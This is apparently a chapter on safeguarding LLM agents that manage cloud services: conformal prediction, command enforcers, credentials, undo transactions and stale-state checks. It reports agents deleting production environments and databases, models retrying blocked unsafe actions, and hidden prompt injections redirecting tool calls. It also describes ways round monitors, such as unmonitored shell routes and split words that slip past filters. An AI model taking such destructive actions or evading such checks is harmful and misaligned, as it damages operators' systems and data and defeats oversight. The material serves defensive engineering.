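Grading decisions with another LLM is faster than using experts, but it can greatly underestimate the error rate. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, discuss an experiment in which GPT-4, now an old model, planned how to rearrange blocks and also judged such plans. An ordinary program checked which plans were valid. Of 100 plans, 45 were invalid, but GPT-4 accepted 38 of these and rejected one of the 55 valid plans. Its grading would therefore have given an error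 rate of 8% instead of the true 45%.

Current models grade much better. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM to grade diagnoses of software failures against a nine-question checklist, and the LLM agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 diagnoses. That is accurate enough to measure success rates of around 60%, but far too inaccurate to confirm an error rate of 0.1%, because the grader's own mistakes would outnumber the errors being measured.

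### Many decisions in a row

Even a small error rate adds up over a long task. If an LLM makes a mistake in 0.1% of its steps, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. At one decision a minute, the web service's manager reaches 1,000 steps in less than 17 hours.

For a 95% chance of 1,000 faultless steps, the error rate per step must be below about 1 in 19,500. Showing this takes about 58,000 faultless single-step trials. Engineers can instead test whole runs. Fifty-nine faultless runs of 1,000 steps give the same assurance with almost the same total number of steps, without assuming that the steps within a run are independent.

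The assumption that steps are independent greatly affects the estimate of how many runs contain a mistake. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, a run of 1,000 steps contains one mistake on average, whether or not the steps are independent. But the share of runs with any mistake can range from 0.1%, if the mistakes are concentrated in as few runs as possible, to 100%, if they are spread evenly. Solko-Breslin and colleagues argue that independence fails for agents because the state of the environment and the outputs of tools affect one another. They therefore calculate an upper bound that holds for every possible correlation, but using it blocks some safe actions.

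### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction lets engineers guarantee how often the set of actions the manager considers includes the right one, instead of bounding how often a single choice is wrong. It works with any model that gives each action a score, even if the scores are poor estimates of the real probabilities.

Engineers start with a calibration set, for example 199 alerts whose right action they know and which they did not use to write the prompt. For each alert they compute a score that is high when the LLM did badly, commonly 1 minus the probability that the LLM gave to the right action. They then sort the scores from smallest to largest. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual rule for N calibration cases and a permitted miss rate α, which is that the threshold is the score at position (N + 1)(1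 − α), rounded up. With N = 199 and α = 5%, this is the 190th smallest score.

If that score is 0.85, the set for a new alert contains every action to which the LLM gives a probability of at least 0.15. In the earlier example, only undoing the release (0.637) and adding copies (0.202) qualify, so the manager asks a person to choose. If undoing the release had a probability of 0.93, it would be the only action in the set and the manager would carry it out.

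The set contains the right action with probability at least 1 − α. The proof assumes only that the new alert is exchangeable with the calibration alerts, meaning that every ordering of the 200 alerts is equally likely. The new alert's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200, ignoring ties, so it is among the 190 smallest with probability 190/200, or 95%. This coverage guarantee holds even if the LLM's probabilities are badly chosen, but the sets are then larger and the LLM asks for help more often.

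A guarantee of 99.9% needs at least 999 calibration alerts. With fewer, the required score would lie beyond the end of the list, so the set would have to contain every action. The guarantee also limits only the overall miss rate, which can be higher among alerts that lead to a set with a single action. If half of all alerts lead to such a set, up to 10% of those actions can be wrong while the overall miss rate stays at 5%.

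#### Robots that ask for help

*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) applies conformal prediction to an LLM that plans for a simulated robot. The robot moves on a small grid, has six possible actions, and receives missions such as putting a yellow ball next to a red key. Conformal prediction produces a set of candidate actions, and a person picks the right one whenever the set contains more than one.

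An agent's individual steps do not satisfy the exchangeability assumption. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that earlier decisions change which situations come later, so good calibration of single steps does not guarantee anything about the whole run. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by calibrating on whole missions. A mission's score is 1 minus the lowest probability that the LLM gave to the correct action at any step. This guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, the set at every step of the plan contains the correct action.

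They calibrated on 400 missions. With a target of 95%, a small open model fine-tuned in the ordinary way completed 98.7% of the test missions correctly and needed help in 12.7% of steps. Their own training method, which penalises sets that contain other actions as well as the correct one, kept the same coverage and reduced the share of steps with help to 9.7%. About half of the missions then needed no help. Before fine-tuning, the model had needed help at every step, because it was often confident in wrong actions and the threshold had to admit all six actions.

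At a help rate of 9.7%, a manager that makes 1,440 decisions a day would ask about 140 questions a day. In the robot experiment, lowering the target to 85% reduced the help rate to 1.0%, which would be about 14 questions a day for this manager, and 97.0% of missions still succeeded. But the guarantee at that setting is only 85%, so an operator who expects 97% is relying on a test result for one kind of task.

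The same ranking argument can limit the opposite mistake, which is blocking a tool call that the request needed. In *T-Lens* (2026), a gate blocks tool calls that score above a cut-off. If the cut-off is the tenth-highest score from 199 calibration requests, the gate blocks a needed call with probability at most 10/200, or 5%.

#### What an average can hide

Conformal coverage is an average over all cases. Suppose 95% of alerts are routine, and the prediction set contains the right action for 99% of them. The other 5% come from database failures, and the set contains the right action for only 19% of those. The average is exactly 95%, so a 95% guarantee holds even though the set usually omits the right action during a database failure. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that hard prompts may get too little coverage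 while easy ones get more than they need. It adds that no method can guarantee exact coverage for each prompt from a finite sample without strong assumptions.

The cases with low coverage may also be the dangerous ones. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studied how often hidden instructions in an email or web page change an argument of an agent's tool call. Some arguments, such as the text of a message, are fairly harmless, but those the paper calls targets determine where a message or payment goes. Targets made up about 12% of all arguments, so a 1% limit on the average violation rate permits a rate as high as about 8% among targets. In one test, the overall rate was 2.9%, under a limit of 10%, yet every attack on a target succeeded.

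Their remedy is to calibrate a separate threshold for each kind of argument. This requires enough examples of each kind, because n examples cannot support a limit below 1/(n + 1). Targets had between 145 and 531 examples per model, which was enough for a 1% limit. Passwords and other credentials had at most 22, and the lowest limits that could be certified for them averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model. The web service has the same problem with deletions. An operator who wants a separate 0.1% limit for them needs at least 999 calibration cases that involve a deletion, and a well-run service may never produce that many.

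### Calculating probabilities from the tokens

In principle, engineers can also use the LLM's token probabilities to calculate the chance of a bad output, just as probabilistic model checking calculates the chance of an outage. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) does this with a tool called LLMChecker.

The user supplies a starting text, a maximum number of new tokens and a function that measures some property of a text, for instance by counting words that refer to men or women. The tool gets the probabilities of the next token from the LLM. It keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 80%, or until it has kept a maximum number, such as 15. It assigns all the remaining probability to a single end state, which it does not explore further. For each token kept, it appends that token to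 the text and repeats the procedure. The result is a tree of possible texts, which is also a Markov chain. The model checker Storm then calculates the probability of reaching a text with a given property.

With Mistral-7B generating five tokens after the starting text "The player won because", the tree had about 255,000 states, and building and checking it took more than 13 hours. The probability of a text that leaned towards male terms was 3.65%, compared with 0.30% for female terms. Gemma-7B concentrated its probability on so few tokens that, with the same settings, the tree had only 94 states and took seven seconds.

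Gross and colleagues call these results exact, which is right for the reduced tree but not for the LLM. If the tool keeps 80% of the probability at each of five steps, the tree represents only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of all outputs. The 3.65% figure is therefore a lower bound. To get an upper bound, engineers would have to count all the unexplored outputs as bad, which could raise the figure to 71% or higher. In their longest experiment, which used ten tokens and kept 60% of the probability at each step, the tree may represent less than 1% of the outputs.

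The cut is a particular problem for rare and dangerous actions. With the earlier probabilities for the web service and a share of 95%, the tool would keep three actions with a combined probability of 98.1%: undoing the release, adding copies and restarting a component. It would leave deleting the environment unexplored and calculate its probability as zero, when it is really 1.9%.

The size of the tree limits the method to short outputs. Two options per token give about 10³⁰ possible texts after 100 tokens, and current models often reason for thousands of tokens before they choose an action. Making the LLM answer immediately with the number of an action from a fixed menu avoids this problem, but engineers can then read off the probabilities without a model checker, and they lose the reasoning that makes the choice good. A more practical approach is to learn a small Markov chain from records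 of an agent's behaviour, although its probabilities are then estimates again.

Each calculation also covers only one starting text. When Gross and colleagues replaced "player" with near-synonyms, the probability of male terms was much higher for "athlete" and "champ" than for "contestant" and "jock". Each new alert would need its own calculation, so the method is more useful for examining one suspicious prompt in detail than for providing assurance about a manager in operation.

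### Success rates on operations benchmarks

Engineers mostly rely on benchmarks to estimate how often LLM agents handle incidents correctly. One of the most realistic is SREGym, by Clark and colleagues, named after site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running. It runs a working cloud application with simulated users and injects a fault, such as a wrong network port or a failing disk. The agent then has up to 30 minutes to submit a diagnosis and repair the system. Each agent attempted each of the 90 problems three times. An ordinary program checks the repair on the live system, and an LLM checks the diagnosis.

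| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both | Both, with unrelated disturbances | Both, on 13 new kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 53.7% | 28.2% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 39.6% | 17.9% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 45.9% | 15.4% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 26.7% | 10.3% |

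Newer models have replaced all of these and would very likely score higher. On a related benchmark, the best score rose from 47% in May (Artificial Analysis, 2026) to 56.2% by late November, achieved by GPT-5.6 Sol (Artificial Analysis, *ITBench-AA Benchmark*). In that benchmark, agents must find the causes of an incident from stored data, without a live system to repair, and the strict scoring rewards naming all the responsible components and no others. The 100% that Rachleff and colleagues reported for Devin Oncall suggests that some benchmarks of this kind are already nearly solved.

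Even if an agent solved all 90 SREGym problems, and the problems were a random sample of real incidents, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on its failure rate would be 3.3%. Results for parts of the benchmark are even less certain. On the 13 new kinds of failure, Claude Code's success rate rose from 28.2% to 48.7% when Clark and colleagues added disturbances. Disturbances are unlikely to help the agent, so much of the difference is probably due to chance.

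A wrong diagnosis does not always lead to a failed repair, which is one reason the simple compounding calculation can be too pessimistic. Without disturbances, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 repaired the system in 89% of the runs with a correct diagnosis and in 62% of the runs without one. Sometimes a standard remedy worked even though the agent did not understand the cause. At other times the agent noticed that the failure persisted and tried something else. An agent can recover this way from a wrong port number but not from a deleted database.

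### From a benchmark to a service in operation

A model's success rate on a benchmark can differ from its rate in operation, because the benchmark's problems are not a random sample of any operator's incidents. Claude Code's 60.7% is an average over 90 problems, 13 of which involve the new kinds of failure. If those kinds made up half of an operator's incidents and the two other groups of problems made up a quarter each, the same results would imply a success rate of about 47%. The operational rate could also be much higher than the benchmark's, since most real alerts are routine. Samani and Atkeson advise testing on inputs like those the system will receive, and adjusting how far the system relies on the LLM as evidence accumulates. Even an operator's own past incidents are an imperfect guide, because each new release of the service can fail in new ways.

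Mistakes in operation also tend to cluster. In one SREGym problem, a disk returns occasional read errors. In three runs each, Stratus and Claude Code always blamed the application and never suggested examining the disk. Repeating the run or asking a second agent would not have helped. In the web service, one such misunderstanding could affect every alert until somebody notices it. A manager that gets all 1,440 alerts wrong on one day, but decides correctly for the rest of the year, has an error rate of 0.27%, which is within the bound from 1,000 faultless trials.

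*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyses how mistakes spread in 95 failed runs of systems made up of several LLM agents. The original mistake typically occurred after 18% of the run, and in 74 runs the agents kept using the resulting false belief. In 68 runs, the record contained information contradicting the mistake before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven of those runs. An LLM annotated the runs, and the sample contains only failures, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents recover. The findings still make independence between steps a poor assumption, since a false belief at step 20 makes a mistake at step 21 more likely.

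Finally, even a change in how a server runs the same model can make test results invalid. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, calibrated conformal prediction for eight small models under 12 combinations of temperature and number format, with a target coverage of 90%. In one comparison, they ran the models in a 4-bit format at temperature 0.5, and coverage was 90.2% when they had calibrated under the same settings. When they had calibrated under other settings, coverage averaged 63.9% and fell as low as 50.8%, although the models and the questions were the same. On other tasks, the effect was sometimes mild or reversed, so an operator cannot correct for it with a fixed margin.

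Operators who know which settings they might use can calibrate a threshold for each and always apply the most conservative one. Doula and Mühlhäuser prove that coverage then holds under all of those settings, though the prediction sets become larger. This does not help when a provider replaces the model, because operators cannot calibrate in advance for weights that do not yet exist.

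## Limiting and reversing the model's actions

When a provider replaces an LLM, earlier test results may no longer apply, but a limit on what the manager can do still holds. The simplest way to impose one is an enforcer, a program between the manager and the managed system that forwards a command only if it belongs to a permitted set A. If every command passes through the enforcer, no command outside A reaches the managed system. This proof, like the earlier one for the limits of 4 and 20 copies, holds whatever the LLM outputs.

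### Conditions for the guarantee

The manager must have no unmonitored route to the system. An agent that can run shell commands might find a password in a configuration file and log in to the database directly, or write a script that a scheduled job runs an hour later. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) closes such routes by running the entire agent in a small virtual machine with a monitor at its edge. Tool calls, shell commands and scripts written by the agent all reach the monitor as file operations or network requests. The guarantee assumes that the virtual machine has no unmonitored connection, that the monitor and its host computer work correctly, and that the LLM's provider does not collude with an attacker.

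The enforcer must also interpret each command exactly as the managed system will. For example, a filter that searches for the word "delete" misses a command that assembles the word from two halves.

Finally, every action in A must be harmless in every state and in every sequence. Reading the number of running copies meets this condition, but hardly any useful change does. For example, restarting a component is harmless only while the others can handle the traffic. An operator who applied the condition strictly would have a manager that only observes and advises. In practice, operators permit some risky actions and restrict how the manager can use them.

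### From credentials to caps

Credentials are usually the firmest limit, because the managed system enforces them itself. A cloud service checks each request against the permissions of the account that sent it. If the manager's account isn't allowed to delete an environment, a deletion request from that account fails no matter which program sends it. This works only if the manager has its own account, since a manager that uses an engineer's account can do everything the engineer can. On 1 December 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced separate credentials for every agent, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*.

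An operator can also divide permissions within the manager. *AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one LLM agent plans but cannot run commands, another runs only read-only commands, and a third can make changes, but only with commands on a fixed list. An instruction hidden in a log can still pass from the reading agent through the plan to the agent that makes changes, so the list is what limits the damage.

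Fixed command formats make commands easier to check. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that repairs cloud applications running on Kubernetes, software that distributes programs over many servers and restarts them when they fail. The system's agents must issue one Kubernetes command at a time. A checker rejects chained commands, loops and nested commands, because nobody can verify every program an LLM might write in a shell language. It also rejects commands that open an interactive session, where an agent would wait forever for input. Without these checks, 10.5% of the commands from the version that used GPT-4o would have hung.

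The decoder can enforce a format earlier, while the LLM is generating its answer. Engineers write a grammar that describes every permitted output. Before drawing each token, the decoder sets to zero the probability of any token that cannot continue a permitted output and rescales the rest. In the earlier example, undoing the release had a probability of 0.637 and deleting the environment 0.019. If the grammar leaves out deletion, these become 0.649 and 0. The grammar should include an option such as "ask a person", so that the LLM doesn't have to pick an action when none fits. If a provider hosts the model, the decoder runs on the provider's servers, so the operator should check the format again when the answer arrives.

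A well-formed command can still contain wrong values. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the decoder forced several small models to answer in a fixed data format that included the version number of the record to be changed. One of the models, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had been shown in 43.7% of its proposals.

Numeric ranges catch some wrong values, but whether they enforce a limit depends on how the command is defined. If the manager can "add up to 4 copies", repeated commands can exceed the limit of 20 unless the enforcer also counts the copies already running. If it can only "set the number of copies to n", with n between 4 and 20, checking n is enough, and the command is safe to repeat.

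Rate limits give people time to notice a mistake. A manager that can remove at most one copy every ten minutes needs two and a half hours to go from 20 copies to 4. The enforcer should count over a moving window, because a limit of three restarts per clock hour allows six within a few minutes, three just before the hour and three just after. Spending caps work similarly. KBY Technologies reports that AWS is previewing one that stops requests to an LLM once a user, group or role has spent a set amount. In a self-managing service, such a cap could stop the manager during an incident, so the service needs a fallback controller.

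Operators can also cap how much may change at once. If only one of six copies can be restarting at any moment, the service keeps five-sixths of its capacity. The enforcer must wait until the restarted copy is answering requests before it allows another restart. If it checked only that each command restarts one copy, a manager that sent a command every ten seconds could have all six down within a minute.

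Cloud companies have started to sell such enforcement as a product. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that AWS Greenlight, in preview since 1 December, turns rules customers write in ordinary language into enforced limits on their agents and uses mathematical proof to check that the agents stay within them. This makes enforcement consistent but can't show that the customer chose the right rules.

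### Permitted steps, harmful sequences

Suppose a web service has six copies running and current traffic needs five. The enforcer allows between 4 and 20 copies and one restart at a time. At 14:03 the manager concludes that too many copies are competing for the database and reduces them to four. At 14:04 responses are even slower, so it restarts one of the four. Both commands are within the enforcer's limits, so it approves them, but the remaining three copies can't handle the traffic and fail one after another.

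Undoing releases can go wrong in the same way. At 14:03 the manager undoes release 58. The 14:04 alert is still based on data from before the reversal took effect, so the manager also undoes release 57, which returns the service to version 56. If release 57 changed how the database stores orders, version 56 may be unable to read recent orders.

Engineers can prevent a particular kind of harm by checking each action against the system's current state before permitting it. They choose a property that holds at the start, such as "at least four copies are answering requests", and allow an action only if the property would still hold afterwards. No sequence of permitted actions can then break the property, because each action preserves it. Mathematicians call such a property an inductive invariant. In the example, this rule would have blocked the restart at 14:04.

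The argument covers only the manager's actions and the chosen property. A crash can still leave three copies, and a service running the minimum of four is still overloaded if traffic needs five. Some harms depend on earlier events rather than the current state, and preventing them requires rules about the order of calls.

### The December 2025 incident at AWS

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to an AWS system in mid-December, and that the tool had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". According to GeekWire, the newspaper cited four people familiar with the matter, who described a 13-hour interruption. Kiro writes software and can run commands for developers, so although it is not a self-managing system, it can have the same access to a running service.

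Amazon published a rebuttal the same day the story spread. It attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and argued that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused it. The interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, and only in one of the company's 39 regions. An AWS spokesperson also called the event brief in a reply to Reuters, which The Standard carried. In its rebuttal, Amazon did not say whether Kiro deleted the environment.

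The newspaper also reported a second incident involving an AI tool. Amazon called the claim that this incident had affected AWS entirely false, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in Amazon.

The two accounts differ more about blame than about permissions. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that the Financial Times found that AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, who did not need a second person's approval. Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". On either account, narrower credentials would have prevented the outage, whether a person or the AI tool chose the action.

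Amazon also pointed out that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before acting. That protection is weaker than a credential, because users configure which actions Kiro can take without asking. After the incident, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems (those that customers use). Peer review is better suited to a coding agent that makes occasional changes than to a manager that makes decisions every minute.

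### STRATUS and transactional no-regression

A manager limited to harmless actions cannot repair much. In STRATUS, the LLM can try risky repairs, and the system reverses those that make matters worse.

STRATUS consists of four agents. A detection agent looks for failures in logs and measurements, and a diagnosis agent investigates their cause. Both have read-only access. A mitigation agent plans and carries out a repair, and an undo agent reverses failed attempts. A state machine written in ordinary code determines which agent runs next, so no LLM can skip a stage or start two repairs at once. The undo agent follows a fixed procedure in which an LLM makes no decisions.

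To decide whether a repair has made matters worse, Chen and colleagues define the severity of a state as a weighted sum of the numbers of active alerts, violated service agreements and unhealthy servers. If all weights are 1, a system with eight alerts, three violations and one unhealthy server has severity 12. A complete outage has infinite severity.

The mitigation agent works in transactions, each a sequence of at most 20 commands:

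1. It records the current state.
2. It runs the commands one by one.
3. It compares severity before and after. If the system is still up and severity has not risen, the changes stay. Otherwise the undo agent restores the recorded state.

Chen and colleagues call the resulting property transactional no-regression. If a failure has severity b when the detection agent finds it, no state between transactions has severity above b.

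The proof is another induction. At the start, severity is b. Suppose it is at most b at some later point between transactions. If an agent only reads, nothing changes. If a transaction succeeds, severity is no higher than when the transaction began, so it is still at most b. If the transaction fails, the undo agent restores the state from before the transaction, when severity was also at most b.

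In one of the paper's examples, the agent moves programs off a faulty server. Severity rises from 12 to 18 during the move and then falls to 9, so the changes stay. In another, the agent installs a faulty version of a program. Severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15.

#### What the proof assumes

The paper assumes that only one agent at a time can change the system, that undoing restores the recorded state exactly, and that no transaction exceeds 20 commands. The induction never uses the 20-command limit. The limit restricts how much can happen inside a transaction, which matters because the theorem does not cover the states in between. In the second example, users see severity 30 even though other agents never do. The limit also doesn't restrict how long such a state lasts or how bad it gets.

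The proof also depends on an assumption the paper does not list, that severity stays the same when the agents do nothing. In a real service, traffic can rise or a disk can fill up while the diagnosis agent is reading logs. The argument supports only the narrower claim that severity is no higher after a completed transaction than before it. Even that comparison can mislead, because if traffic falls during a harmful repair, alerts may clear by themselves, and the system then keeps the repair.

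Harm that raises no alert does not count either, so an agent that deleted all backups to free disk space could lower the severity and pass the check. With equal weights, the weighted sum also counts a repair as an improvement if it clears three alerts and causes two new violations. The definition has the mitigation agent make the comparison, and that agent relies on an LLM. An operator who wants the guarantee to hold for every LLM output should therefore move the comparison into ordinary code.

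#### How the undo works

The guarantee depends mostly on the assumption that undo is exact. Before each change, STRATUS saves the previous state of the affected object on a stack. To undo a transaction, the undo agent restores the saved states one at a time, starting with the latest. If the agent changed a program's settings twice and then deleted a running copy, the undo agent restores the copy, then the settings from before the second change, then the original settings.

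Kubernetes suits this method because engineers declare a desired state, such as "six copies of version 57", and Kubernetes works towards it. Restoring an old declaration therefore returns Kubernetes to the old state, at least as far as declarations describe it. STRATUS rejects actions that it cannot reverse, such as deleting a namespace (a group of Kubernetes objects). It replaces some others with reversible versions, so that "deleting" a file moves it to a backup volume. Where possible, the agent also does a dry run first, in which Kubernetes reports what a command would do without doing it.

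#### Results on AIOpsLab and ITBench

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two benchmarks that inject faults into running cloud applications. To measure the value of undoing actions, they compared three versions, all using GPT-4o: the full system, one that retried from wherever the last attempt had ended, and one limited to a single attempt.

| Version | AIOpsLab: repaired, of 13 | ITBench: repaired, of 18 |
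|---|---|---|
| Retry after undoing | 9 | 9 |
| Retry without undoing | 3 | 9 |
| One attempt | 2 | 2 |

The best other agent with the same model repaired 46% of the AIOpsLab problems and 9% of the ITBench ones. Undoing actions made a large difference on AIOpsLab, though 13 problems are too few to say how large. It made no difference on ITBench. In eight of those problems, the injected fault disappeared when the agent restarted the affected program, because the fault injector did not recognise the new copy. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting may not fix real faults such as a wrong setting or defective hardware.

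More than 80% of the AIOpsLab problems needed at least one retry, and more than 30% needed five or more. The average time was 812 seconds, compared with 223 for the best other agent. Users of a live service would experience several failed repairs in those 13 and a half minutes.

GPT-4o is an old model, and the SREGym results for STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 suggest that newer ones do much better. Yang and colleagues report that AOI solved 66.3% of the 86 AIOpsLab tasks, most of which require only detection or diagnosis, compared with an earlier best of 41.9%. These figures count a task as solved if any of five runs succeeds. On a live service, five fresh attempts are possible only if the actions of each failed run can be undone.

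### What nobody can undo

Chen and colleagues concede that perfect undo is not yet possible in practice, especially for data inside applications and for effects on outside systems. If a manager restores a database from last night's backup, the orders that customers have placed since are lost. It can recreate a copy of the service, but not what the old copy held in memory or the requests it dropped. The manager also cannot recall an email or make a leaked password secret again. Sometimes a second action compensates for the first, as a refund does for a mistaken charge, although the customer will have seen both.

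Whether a loss is permanent may also depend on somebody else. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using the coding agent Claude Code to update a website when it erased the live site, including a database with years of course data. Because of a set-up mistake on a new laptop, the automation misidentified which resources were real and which were safe to delete. The deletion would have been harmless if the resources had been duplicates, as the agent assumed. Grigorev eventually recovered the data with help from AWS support, but such help is a poor basis for a guarantee.

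If an action is irreversible, the remaining option is to delay it. The monitor in KAIROS can hold an action back until it has more evidence, and Hempel and colleagues guarantee that nothing becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it. Until then, file changes go to a copy that only the agent sees. A network request that only returns a confirmation can wait while the agent continues with a stand-in reply. If the agent needs the real reply, the monitor has to decide immediately whether to release the request.

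For most actions, a manager needs to see the real result, such as whether latency improves, before it decides what to do next. Deletion is an exception because the service rarely needs data to be gone within a minute. The enforcer can instead block access to the data, keep it for a week and let a person cancel the deletion.

Undoing an action by restoring an earlier state can erase later changes. If the manager records the state at 14:03, an engineer corrects a setting at 14:05, and the manager restores the recorded state at 14:06, the correction is lost. The lock in STRATUS prevents its own agents from overwriting each other's changes in this way, but it does not stop people or other programs from making changes.

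### Decisions based on outdated state

The same problem can arise before the manager acts. If an LLM takes 45 seconds to decide, the system state it used is at least 45 seconds old by the time it finishes. If an engineer installs a corrected release during that time, the command "undo the latest release" removes the correction.

The standard remedy is to make the command conditional, so the system checks the state and makes the change in one indivisible step. Zheng and colleagues compared several such checks on 16 operations, including restarting a job and deleting a file, in the database PostgreSQL. Another program changed the data after the agent read it but before the agent wrote to it. Some changes made the planned action unsafe, and others did not matter.

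A version check blocks the action if the record has changed at all since the agent read it. A condition check tests whether the facts that make the action safe still hold. Before publishing a data set, for example, it tests whether the data set still passes validation. If only an audit field has changed, the version check blocks the action needlessly, while the condition check allows it.

Without any check, 45.5% of the scripted actions were unsafe. With a check followed by a separate write, the same percentage were unsafe when the other program made its change between the two steps. When changes came at random times, at most 0.2% of actions were unsafe because the gap between the steps was so short. The version check and the condition check both blocked every anticipated hazard, but the version check also blocked 80% of the actions that had remained safe, while the condition check blocked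 none of them. The study fixed the mix of harmful and harmless changes in advance, so these percentages do not predict how often either kind would occur in operation.

The condition check protects only against hazards that somebody thought of. Zheng and colleagues tested five that its conditions did not cover, such as an expired approval, and it let all five through. The cruder version check stopped three, because they changed the record the agent had read. It missed the other two, which changed data elsewhere. In one of these, another program started to use a file just before the agent deleted it.

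Adding "and nothing uses this file" to the deletion command did not fully solve that problem. When the two operations overlapped, the database checked the condition against data from just before the other program finished, and the file was lost in all 100 trials. The losses stopped when both programs had to take the same lock first. A guarantee about shared data therefore requires cooperation from every program that writes it, including programs unrelated to the manager.

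The version number should also come from the software that served the data, not from the LLM. When Zheng and colleagues used the number the models wrote in their proposals, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe changes. Sometimes a model wrote a wrong number that happened to match the new version of the record, so the check passed. When the software recorded the numbers itself, no unsafe change got through.

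A blocked manager may try again. When an action was blocked and any retry would have been unsafe, the models still retried 48.2% of the time if they were told only that the version had changed and were shown a possibly outdated copy of the data. The rate fell to 1.6% when the message included the failed condition and the current value. These were small open models, and larger ones might handle a vague message better. The check blocks unsafe retries whatever the message, so a good message mainly saves time.

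In the web service, the manager should send "undo release 58 if it is still the current release". The condition checks the most important fact and also prevents the double undo from the earlier example.

### Lost replies and half-finished changes

Sometimes the manager cannot determine whether its command took effect. Suppose it sends "add two copies", the service adds them, and the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. If the manager repeats the command, the service adds four copies in total instead of two. Repeating a payment command in this situation would charge the customer twice.

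In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured how agents cope with such faults. They ran each task twice with the same settings, once normally and once with an injected fault. The main experiment used 12 simulated business tasks, two small Llama models and 2,880 pairs of runs, and the fault was always a lost confirmation. The agents completed the task in 83.5% of the normal runs. When they had completed the normal run, they recovered from the fault in only 46.7% of cases.

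The low recovery rate probably comes more from the software around the models than from their judgement. The simplest set-up automatically repeats a failed call up to three times, which caused duplicate effects in 53.3% of runs. Two newer commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, did no better with this set-up and recovered in only 21.5% of cases.

The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label that stays the same when the agent repeats a call. A server that has already seen the label returns the earlier result instead of repeating the action. The keys helped only modestly at first, because just three of the 12 simulated services recognised them. When Sah and colleagues changed all 12 services to recognise the keys, the commercial models recovered in 97.2% of cases and caused no duplicates. Kiro's incident agents use a related method. According to Somarouthu, if ten agents notice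 the same incident, a conditional write ensures that they file only one ticket.

Recovery also depends on when the fault occurs. Sah and colleagues compared faults at three moments in four tasks that involve several changes, again with the commercial models.

| Recovery method | Fault before the change | Fault during the change | Confirmation lost after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the call | 77.2% | 0% | 43.1% |
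| Repeat with a key, where supported | 77.4% | 0% | 46.0% |
| Check the state first, then repeat if needed | 76.9% | 25.9% | 75.0% |

If a fault occurs before the change, repeating the action is safe because nothing has happened yet. If only the confirmation is lost, the manager needs to check whether the change was made, which the web service's manager can do by counting the copies. Faults in the middle of a change are the hardest to handle. Checking first rescued only one of the four tasks, the installation of a new version, where a query showed that the version was already in place and the agent only had to redirect traffic to it. In another task, a leftover lock file blocked every further attempt.

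Sah and colleagues conclude that seeing a half-finished change is not enough if the agent has no permitted way to repair it. Permitting repairs conflicts with the first guarantee, which is strong because the agent's permissions are narrow. For example, an agent with four permitted actions may recognise a leftover lock file but be unable to remove it. The operator then has to permit a fifth action, which must be safe even if another program is still using the lock.

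## Checking plans and tool calls before execution

Some useful actions, such as removing a leftover lock file, are safe only in certain situations. An operator can still permit such an action if the manager has to check the situation first. If the LLM writes out its plan before anything runs, in a sufficiently restricted language, another program can prove that the check precedes the action in every possible execution of the plan.

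### Conditions on calls and on sequences of calls

A tool contract consists of a precondition, which must hold before the call, and a postcondition, which must hold after it. For a tool that sets a service's target number of copies to n, the precondition could be that n is between 4 and 20, and the postcondition that the target is now n. *ToolGate* (2026) describes software that lets the LLM choose only among tools whose preconditions hold in the current state, and checks each result against the tool's postcondition before adding it to that state. A latency reading of −3 milliseconds, for example, would fail this check.

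*ARBITER* (Habibi and Leon-Garcia, 2026) applies a similar idea to repairs on Kubernetes. The planner, which can be an LLM or a set of rules, must propose one of four actions: add a copy, add some processor capacity, move a copy or undo a release. Each proposal includes its target, preconditions, expected effect and resource limit, and ordinary code validates it. This code rejected one of 78 recorded LLM proposals, which would have added three copies when the limit was one. In ten tests with a faulty release, the rule-based planner always chose to undo it, whereas Kubernetes' own autoscaler either added copies of the faulty version or did nothing.

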